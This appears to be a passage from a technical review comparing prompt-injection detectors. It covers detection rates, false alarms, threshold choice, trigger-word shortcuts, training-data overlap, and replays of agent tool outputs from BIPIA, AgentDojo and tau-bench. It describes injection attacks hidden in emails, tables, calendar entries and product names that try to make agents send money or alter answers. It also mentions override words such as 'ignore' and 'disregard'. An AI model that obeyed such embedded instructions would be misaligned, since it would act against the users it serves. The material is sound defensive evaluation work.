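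A detector's purpose also excuses fewer of its misses than it first appears to. Corll tested the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model on 524 texts, in which all the attacks were attempts to take control of an LLM, and it flagged 44.35% of them. The comparison favoured Corll's own classifier, which was trained on data selected in the same way, and Corll defines an attack more broadly than Meta does, since Meta requires an explicit attempt to override instructions. But a buyer would probably still expect a product called Prompt Guard to catch more than half of these attacks.

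Buyers are most easily misled about indirect injection. The Mozilla.ai blog post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* lists "Prompt Injection Detection" as the task of both Deepset and PIGuard, but says that none of the models it tested were built specifically for risks to agents, in which it includes indirect injection. Most definitions of prompt injection cover the indirect kind, so if developers meant a detector only for direct attacks, the product's description is more at fault than the buyer who believed it.

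The definition of an attack also affects how many flags count as false alarms. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in jailbreak-style text and labelled the results harmless because they were measuring harmful intent. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 81.9% of the harmless texts in their jailbreak tests. Under Meta's definition, a flag on one of these texts would be correct if the wrapper told the model to set aside its instructions.

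### Commercial detectors

Many companies rent a detector with their cloud service instead of downloading one. Microsoft offers Azure Prompt Shields, Amazon offers Bedrock Guardrails and Google offers Model Armor. Lakera Guard is available separately. Published tests differ widely on how much these products catch.

| Test | Attacks | Azure | Bedrock | Model Armor | Lakera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
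| Waibl and colleagues | Two public injection datasets | – | – | – | 95.6% |
| Shah | 32 indirect injections | 1 of 32 | Not scored | 0 of 32 | – |
| Wavestone | Automated injections and jailbreaks | 95–97% | 95–97% | 95–97% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 852 attacks and harmful requests | 83.9% | 87.2% | – | 95.3% |

Lakera Guard has the best independent evidence. Waibl and colleagues found that it caught 95.6% of attacks but also flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. On the same two datasets, the openly available PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, so the paid product raised about fifty times as many false alarms. No general-purpose language model in the comparison caught more than 69.2%, but the researchers had asked these models to look for harm, not injections. Both datasets have been public since 2024 or earlier, so developers may have trained on them, and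 the benchmark doesn't cover agents.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is the only one of the four tests that focuses on indirect injection. Shah, who works at Amazon but carried out the study independently, placed 32 attacks in material that an agent would read while fixing faults in a cloud system. Azure Prompt Shields and ProtectAI's openly available detector each caught one, and Model Armor caught none. Shah did not score Bedrock Guardrails because it did not inspect tool results, so an injection arriving that way would have reached the model unscreened.

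The sample is small, at 32 attacks, and Shah wrote all of them. Even if they were a random sample of such attacks, a detector that caught none of them could have a true detection rate of up to about 11%. But a larger sample would be very unlikely to bring these results near 90%. Shah also reports that the detectors flagged the same attacks when the surrounding material was removed, so a test that uses bare injections could greatly overstate how many a product would catch inside a real document.

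*Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, comes to a much more favourable conclusion. All three cloud products blocked 95% to 97% of the prompts that an automated attack tool generated. Those prompts focused on harmful content and breaches of privacy, and the published results don't separate injections from jailbreaks. On a separate set of prompts, a third of them malicious, each cloud product had an F1 score above 80%, and Azure's filter flagged no legitimate prompts.

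Wavestone's 95% and Shah's one in 32 may differ mostly because the tests used different kinds of attack, as in Fomin's table. The two tests can't establish this, because they also differed in their settings and in who wrote the attacks. They do show that a high score on prompts typed by users doesn't imply a high score on text returned by tools.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest detection rate, 96.5%, for DKnownAI Guard, which is made by the company they work for. They counted an attack as caught if either a product's attack detector or its harmful-content filter flagged it. An injection with violent wording could count as caught even if the attack detector missed it, so the rates don't measure injection detection alone. The 166 harmless texts in the test were difficult because public datasets had originally labelled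 all of them malicious. Azure wrongly flagged 14.5% of them, Lakera 12.7% and Bedrock 10.2%.

Vendors' own rankings disagree. NeuralTrust claims its detector beats Bedrock by 18 percentage points on jailbreaks and Azure by 59, at equal false-positive rates, which would put Bedrock far ahead of Azure. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a leaderboard with GuardionAI's detector in first place, puts Azure ahead, with 27.9% of attacks caught to Bedrock's 5.7%. In both rankings, the vendor's own product comes first. The attacks and settings differ, so both rankings could be accurate, but neither shows which product would do better on a buyer's own traffic.

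Fomin's table gives a separate detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated false-positive rate. No independent public equivalent seems to exist for Azure, Bedrock or Model Armor. The broadband company could collect some of this data itself by running each product on a few hundred of its own emails, with and without injected instructions.

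## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A trial on a few hundred emails would give the broadband company a score for each email, but the company would still have to choose a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more customers. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard on about 24,000 texts.

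| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Nearly 2% of harmless texts score above 0.999, so the company would have to raise the threshold almost to 1 to make false alarms rare. At that threshold, the detector would miss seven of every eight attacks.

Lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.5 catches 5.8 more of every 100 attacks and flags 1.1 more of every 100 harmless texts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, then in a million texts the lower threshold catches 58 more attacks and blocks about 11,100 more harmless texts, or roughly 190 for each extra attack caught. The lower threshold is then worthwhile only if a missed attack harms the company more than about 190 times as much as a blocked harmless text. That might be true of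 an attack that leaks an account record, but not of one that makes an assistant tell a joke.

### When attacks are rare

The same arithmetic determines precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks. If π is the share of all texts that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one text in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts. Among 100,000 texts, it would flag 80 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless texts. Only 80 of the 1,079 flags would be correct, a precision of about 7%. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

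Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for the DeBERTa detector they trained. Its precision is 89% when one text in ten is an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. AUC doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on the share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors that examine an agent's whole run for signs of an attack. One had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

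A detector with a precision of 7% can still be useful to an analyst, who would have 1,079 flagged messages to read instead of 100,000. Each flagged message is 74 times as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. But if a gateway blocked flagged messages automatically, 93% of its blocks would be false alarms, and a single false alarm can stop an agent's whole task.

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an assumption. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible attack rates. It also points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. The broadband company could apply a strict threshold only when the assistant is about to send account details, and accept more false alarms in those cases.

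### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Jacob and colleagues argue that an operator should first decide what false-alarm rate is tolerable and then judge the detector by how many attacks it catches at that rate. Their case is strongest for a company that provides a model to others and screens every request. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat, where users have no application to subvert and little reason to attack themselves. They doubt that any provider would accept a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use.

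The table gives some of their results, with detection rates at three false-positive rates. InjecGuard is the earlier name of PIGuard.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% |
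| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% |

Prompt Guard has a clearly higher AUC than InjecGuard, but it catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and more at 0.1%. A test report therefore has to state the false-positive rate rather than just call it "low". Near the upper limit of AUC, small differences can also accompany large differences in detection. The AUCs of the two PromptShield models differ by 0.022, but the larger model catches more than twice as many attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

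The table is better evidence about which measure to use than about which detector to choose. Jacob and colleagues trained PromptShield on attacks built from the same templates as many of the test attacks, though with different linking phrases and mostly different source texts. The other detectors were not trained on attacks built from those templates.

A reported detection rate also depends on which data were used to set the threshold. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the test data and say they should have used separate data. Liu did the same and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, using a large sample of harmless texts. *PVDetector* (2026) illustrates common practice, setting the threshold so that at most one of 100 harmless queries is flagged. A threshold that actually flags 3% of harmless queries would pass this check about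 one time in five. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to test about 3,000 representative harmless texts and get no flags.

Even a large sample helps only if it resembles the traffic the detector will see. Jacob and colleagues set PromptShield's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless application requests. It then flagged 1.6% of ordinary chat messages, and a version trained without chat data flagged 2.2%.

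### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench to measure how detectors handle harmless text about security or instructions. The main collection has 35,000 examples, slightly more than half of them injections. They used 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. They kept all rewordings of one original in the same group, so the test set contained no paraphrases of training examples. Five separate stress sets cover difficult harmless text, types of attack, specialist subjects, unusual formats and attacks with altered spelling or characters.

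The harmless stress set has 1,472 texts. Shire and Kim took 872 from three public collections of chats and instructions, keeping those that mentioned topics such as security, system prompts or prompt design. They wrote the other 600 to sound as much like attacks as harmless text can, for example by explaining how an attack works or describing a guardrail. A second annotator, who did not know the original labels, agreed with the first on whether a text was harmless in 199 of 200 sampled cases, so labelling mistakes can explain little of the results below.

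Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three themselves: a simple classifier that weights words and word pairs, a small encoder called DistilBERT, and DeBERTa. ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors, and Shire and Kim class Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 as broader safety classifiers. The results below use each detector's 0.5 threshold or native verdict.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | Public stress texts flagged | Purpose-written stress texts flagged |
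|---|---|---|---|
| Word-weight classifier | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The F1 column favours the three trained detectors, whose training and test texts came from the same sources. DeBERTa has an F1 score of 0.988 and flags only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless texts in the main test, but it flags 31.4% of the stress texts from public collections, which a reader could not predict from the F1 score alone.

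Shire and Kim conclude that training specifically on injections makes excessive blocking worse, but ProtectAI v2, an injection detector, has the lowest false-alarm rate on the public texts. It also misses 14% of the attacks in the main test.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in five training runs of each trained detector, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public stress texts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-weight classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

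In one DeBERTa run, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could stop the detector from flagging at most about 5% of the harmless stress texts, because only about 5% scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Another 32.1% scored 0.9 or more and would still be flagged. The threshold search may have missed some very high values, however. Shire and Kim chose operating thresholds in steps of 0.002, and a search with the same steps could not separate scores between 0.998 and 1. Jacob and colleagues found a threshold in that range that reduced Prompt Guard's false alarms to 1%.

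Making the scores less extreme does not help. Shire and Kim tried a standard correction that divides the difference between the detector's two outputs by a constant T:

s = σ((z<sub>m</sub> − z<sub>b</sub>) / T)

With T at about 2 for DeBERTa, the scores matched the observed frequency of attacks more closely, and the average error fell by half. But dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the texts or move any score across 0.5, so the detector flagged exactly the same harmless texts as before.

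A text's format and subject also affect the rate of false alarms. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless stress texts in JSON, a format that many tools return, DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them. Outside the security stress set, the word-weight classifier flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts but no harmless medical ones.

### From difficult text to ordinary traffic

None of these stress rates estimates how often a detector would block ordinary customers. Shire and Kim chose the texts because they were difficult, and they warn against reading the results as a forecast. A forecast needs q, the share of an application's harmless traffic that resembles the stress texts:

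F = qF<sub>hard</sub> + (1 − q)F<sub>ordinary</sub>

DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of harmless texts about security or instructions and 1.2% of ordinary ones. At these rates, it would flag about 1.5% of the broadband company's harmless messages if 1% of them concern security or instructions. For a chatbot that teaches security, where half the harmless messages might be of this kind, it would flag about 16%. Both results are rough, since the shares are guesses and the "ordinary" texts are paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini wrote, not real messages.

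The 31.4% is an average that depends on how many texts came from each collection. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the texts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. Of the 872 texts, 664 came from LMSYS. If a third had come from each collection, the average would have been 20%.

### What harder training examples repaired

An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to train the detector on more harmless texts of the kind it wrongly flags. Shire and Kim added 419 such texts, written for this purpose and none of which were in the test set, to the training data and retrained both encoders.

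| Harmless stress texts flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra examples almost eliminated false alarms on texts written in the same way but did not change DeBERTa's false alarms on the public texts. DistilBERT improved somewhat on the public texts, but its results varied too much across five training runs to show that the gain was real. F1 barely changed on the main test and fell slightly for both models on specialist subjects.

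The problem does not seem to be too few examples. Shire and Kim repeated the training with 100, 200, 300 and 419 examples and found no downward trend in false alarms on the public texts. They did not try adding examples from public collections, so the experiment doesn't show that harder examples are useless in general. A company that collected its own false alarms and trained on those might do better.

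The experiment also shows how developers can overestimate their progress. If the stress set had contained only the 600 purpose-written texts, DeBERTa's false alarms would have appeared solved.

### Trigger words

The leading explanation for these false alarms is that detectors learn a shortcut. Words such as "ignore" are common in attacks, so a classifier can do well in training by reacting to the word instead of the sentence's meaning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure this. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a set of attacks than in a set of harmless texts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences using the remaining words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. NotInject has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three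 of these words.

ProtectAI v2 flagged 23.9% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52.2% of those with two and 54.0% of those with three. The rate for GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rose from 4.4% to 21.2%. The increase fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because the sentences differ in other ways. Of the 113 sentences with one trigger word, 16 are on technical subjects, compared with 41 of those with three, so topic may account for part of the rise.

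The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of NotInject, perhaps more because of its labels than because of trigger words. It had separate outputs for injections and jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues found that it labelled even a greeting an injection, and after consulting its developers they counted only the jailbreak output.

A detector that rarely flags anything will also have a low false-alarm rate on NotInject. LlamaGuard 3 passed 99.7% of the sentences in Li and Liu's test but caught only 28% of attacks. Newer guard models also raise few false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5% of the sentences with three trigger words and Granite flagged 10.6%. Such models mainly detect harmful content, so their low false-alarm rates are weak evidence that they can tell an injection from a harmless sentence with the same words.

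*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) provides stronger evidence by changing one word at a time. Inserting a single trigger word into harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, while matched control words did not, so the trigger word itself caused the increase in the systems tested. The effect appeared both in guard systems and in language models trained to resist injections.

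The word-weight classifier in PIDS-Bench relies on vocabulary. This is clear from its weights, in which "disregard", "system" and "instructions" count heavily towards an attack. Terms for overriding instructions appear in 22.7% of the public stress texts. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public texts with an instruction-like form, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. Differences between the source collections explain part of this correlation. Shire and Kim hypothesize that the encoders rely on surface features much as the word-weight classifier does, but they did not examine what the encoders had learned.

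### PIGuard's attempted remedy

Li and Liu tried to remove the shortcut with a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They trained a detector in the usual way, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can hardly be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with the new sentences included. The published version is *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

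| Harmless sentences added | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 24.1% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 22.6% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 28.9% |

With 1,000 sentences, the detector raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than with none. Beyond 500, however, each reduction in false alarms came with more missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy, but they based that choice on the same figures they report as the detector's main results, so those results slightly overstate its performance.

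A more serious doubt is that the test may be too similar to the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training sentences and NotInject by building harmless sentences around one, two or three suspicious words. In a similar setup, Shire and Kim's extra examples worked very well but then failed on text from elsewhere. Li and Liu offer some evidence from outside data. On difficult harmless texts from Lakera's PINT benchmark, the method cut false alarms from 12.1% to 8.8%. But their final detector still flagged 23.9% of the harmless prompts from another benchmark, WildGuard.

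*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports the same trade-off after six changes to its guard's training data and one to its training objective. The guard repeatedly either caught more disguised harmful requests but also blocked more disguised harmless ones, or caught fewer and blocked fewer. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) report large reductions in both kinds of error after training on examples set in a particular application's context, though the clearest gains are on datasets they generated.

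Some false alarms are unrelated to trigger words. *PIShield* (2025) describes a detector that looks for instructions in outside text, and predicts that the detector will flag harmless instructions that belong there, such as an emailed invoice request that a customer has asked the assistant to handle.

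## Whether a benchmark score predicts performance elsewhere

PIGuard came first in a public comparison in November 2025, despite its false alarms. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested ten detectors on attacks from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. PIGuard had an F1 of 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables, and Mozilla.ai judged that only PIGuard performed well on both. Miller, in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, announced the result for Washington University in St. Louis, where some of PIGuard's developers work. A broadband company whose assistant reads a support mailbox could easily have chosen PIGuard on this evidence.

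The test was easier than screening a real mailbox. Mozilla.ai took all its attacks from BIPIA and its harmless texts from WildGuardMix, a collection of chat prompts, so only the attacks were inside emails or tables. A detector that flagged anything resembling an email would have had a perfect score on the email half. A detector could also get a high F1 score despite many false alarms. PIGuard caught 96% of the 11,250 email attacks with a precision of 0.79, which implies that it flagged about 2,900 of the 11,248 harmless prompts, or about a quarter.

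Other detectors performed very differently on the two halves. Sentinel, for example, caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables. In October 2026, Liu tested whether such benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent.

### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu tested fifteen downloadable detectors and two LLM judges on BIPIA and on two benchmarks that simulate agents. AgentDojo has office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both agent benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved what the tools returned, which gave 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Nobody had planted anything in the data, so every saved output was harmless.

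Liu produced injected outputs by putting attacks in the parts of AgentDojo's data that an outsider could have written, such as the description of a calendar event, and running the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from its clean version. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack's wording, but AgentDojo returns its outputs in YAML, a text format that breaks long passages across lines, so the search labelled every output carrying one multi-line attack as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

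τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, assuming that marketplace sellers write those names. This gave 584 injected outputs. Liu acknowledges that another placement, such as customer reviews, might favour different detectors. For BIPIA, Liu inserted attacks into the benchmark's own emails, tables and code, so the harmless and injected texts had the same form, unlike those in Mozilla.ai's test.

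Both agent benchmarks return tidy, synthetic records. A real mailbox search returns emails with signatures, quoted replies and broken formatting, so the broadband company should expect different rates on its own data.

### How the rankings change

The table gives each detector's detection rate, in percent, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Liu set the threshold separately for each benchmark.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
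|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 31.7 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 68.7 |
| TestSavant | 16.3 | 27.8 | 24.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| JasperLS | 4.9 | 23.4 | 18.7 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 4.6 | 61.1 | 21.9 |
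| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 |
| ProtectAI v2, small | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 23.3 |
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
| LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 55.3 | 78.3 |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for classification, catches 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo but only 15.2% of those in τ-bench, while Sheltron does better on τ-bench than on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, released in 2026, leads on both agent benchmarks but misses most of the injections in BIPIA. The table includes no commercial services. Because every attack is a fixed text, Liu treats the rates as upper limits on what the detectors would catch against an attacker who adapts.

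Liu measured how far the rankings agree with Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to τ-bench. It takes every pair of detectors and checks whether the one that does better on the first benchmark also does better on the second. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse it, with no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. The fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 53 pairs keep their order and 52 reverse it, so τ is (53 − 52)/105, or about 0.01. BIPIA scores therefore predict which of two detectors will do better on AgentDojo about as well as a coin toss. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, 67 pairs keep their order and 38 reverse it, so τ is 0.28. Between BIPIA and τ-bench, τ is 0.31.

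With only fifteen detectors, τ would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the results don't prove that the benchmarks are unrelated. A moderate link between the two agent benchmarks is quite possible, but even then a buyer would find many reversals like Prismor's.

The AgentDojo rates also depend on fewer harmless outputs than the 585 Liu lists. Those were gathered with three attack templates, but an output counted as harmless only if it matched its clean version, so they appear to be the same 195 outputs counted three times. Flagging two of the 195 would exceed the 1% limit, so one or two unusual harmless outputs with high scores could ruin a detector's result. PIGuard, for example, gives its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message that only confirms a password change.

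PIGuard catches 2.1% of the AgentDojo injections at 1% false positives, but 73.1% at its default threshold, where it also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. It can recognise many of the attacks, but some harmless outputs score just as high, so limiting false positives to 1% means missing most attacks. PIGuard's exact rate at 1% false positives is uncertain. The Llama judge's is too, and Liu gives a range of 27% to 75% for it. The τ-bench rates are probably more reliable because they use 1,533 harmless outputs.

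The wording of AgentDojo's attacks affects detection rates less than the choice of benchmark does. Of the attacks written with five other templates, PIGuard caught 7.9%, Prismor 79.4% and Horizon-Labs 87.9%.

### What the detectors had seen in training

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for BIPIA's attacks and clean texts. It contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with attacks already inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, along with 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

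None of the test-half attacks appeared in the training data, so PIGuard's developers had kept to the benchmark's rules. PIGuard detected 95.1% of the test-half attacks and 97.9% across both halves, so having seen the exact attacks made little difference. But both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of text, and PIGuard had trained on more than a thousand examples. It scored well on material that closely resembles its training data, but AgentDojo's records do not resemble that data closely. Liu's search could find only exact copies, so the real overlap may be larger.

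PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts, whereas in τ-bench the attacks appear inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Liu concludes that having seen an attack's wording doesn't help when the surrounding text is new.

Nine attacks are a small basis for that conclusion. If Liu's sampling spread the attacks evenly, only about 85 of the 584 outputs contained an unfamiliar attack. The nine might also have been easier to detect than the familiar ones, which would hide a benefit of training. A large benefit is unlikely, but the comparison can't rule out a benefit of several percentage points.

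The second case is Horizon-Labs, whose training script uses public datasets, including five with injections planted in documents or tool responses. Liu searched those five and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Horizon-Labs still led on both agent benchmarks, so its results don't come from memorising the attacks. The Llama judge's AgentDojo score doesn't come from memorisation either, because the model's training data end six months before AgentDojo's release.

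Liu argues from these cases that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well but some other results less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, but it catches only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Meta mentions no such training in the model cards for Prompt Guard 2, but both versions catch more than half the injections on each agent benchmark. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit orders to the model, much like the override attempts that Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to find, so an attack's wording may matter as well as the form of the surrounding text.

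The detectors also differ in size, age and the length of text they can read. PIGuard reads up to 512 tokens and Horizon-Labs up to 2,048. Liu's audit compares finished products, so it can't isolate the effect of the form an attack takes. A researcher could do that by training two copies of the same model on the same attacks, one with the attacks written as short prompts and the other with them placed inside tool outputs.

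### Injections with different goals

All of AgentDojo's attacks are designed to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks have more varied goals, so Liu also calculated detection rates by goal, again at a 1% false positive rate.

Attacks that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, such as an email telling the broadband assistant to write a poem, were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks meant to change how the model answers the user's question, such as by reversing the text, but only 16% of one group of attacks involving code. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the two groups of code attacks but only 1% of the attempts to change an answer.

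Part of the reason is probably that Liu's prompt covered only unrequested actions and tasks. An instruction to answer in reverse changes the user's task without adding another. A broader prompt might catch this instruction, perhaps with more false alarms, but Liu used only one prompt.

How much these misses matter depends on the application. An unwanted poem would annoy a customer, while an injection that changed the answer to her question about refunds could cost her money. Someone who judged a detector only by its AgentDojo score would not see either miss.

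Sheltron can accept the user's request in a separate part of its input, although its developers don't document this use. When Liu supplied the request, Sheltron's AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, its false-positive rate at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The request may well help a detector trained to use it.

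### From false alarms to blocked tasks

Because agents usually read several tool outputs per task, even a modest false-positive rate can stop many tasks. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and a task needs n of them, then the chance that the detector blocks the task is

B = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent. AgentDojo's tasks average about 3.5 outputs and τ-bench's about 2.3. The table compares the formula's predictions with the share of tasks that had at least one flagged output in Liu's replay, at each detector's default threshold.

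| Detector and benchmark | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by formula | Tasks blocked, in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron, AgentDojo | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger), AgentDojo | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
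| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |

The formula's estimate is close to the true figure for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo but 20 points too high for Prompt Guard 1. One reason is that false alarms cluster. A detector that flags one bank record because of its format will probably flag the next one too, and the second flag can't block a task that the first already blocked. Tasks also differ in length, so using the average length in the formula makes the estimate too high.

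The formula still gives a rough idea of how strict a threshold has to be. To block no more than 5% of harmless tasks with 3.5 outputs each, a company would need a false-positive rate below about 1.5% per output. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that read 20 outputs per task would have about 18% of its harmless tasks blocked.

A buyer could not have predicted these losses from false alarms on ordinary text. In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, far below its 30.1% on AgentDojo's records. The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67. Liu calls this behaviour stable, which is true mostly of the ranking. Prismor's false-positive rate rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, and Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%.

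Part of the problem is formatting. When Liu removed the YAML field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. Setting Sheltron's source marker to a tool result instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes take an operator almost no effort, but they didn't fix detection at a strict threshold. With field names removed and the false-positive rate held at 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections. Shire and Kim's own DeBERTa detector was similarly sensitive to formatting. It flagged 91.8% of harmless stress texts after they added an opening that imitated an instruction, more than when they wrapped the texts in JSON.

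Liu's replay counts the tasks a detector would stop, without running an agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results from live AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 60.9% of the users' tasks with no defence and 32.0% with an injection detector. Correct detections add to the loss from false alarms, because dropping a flagged output also removes any genuine information in it. Some of AgentDojo's tasks are also flawed. In one, the injection replaced the contents of the bill the user had asked the agent to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task with any defence.

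### Leaving out a whole dataset

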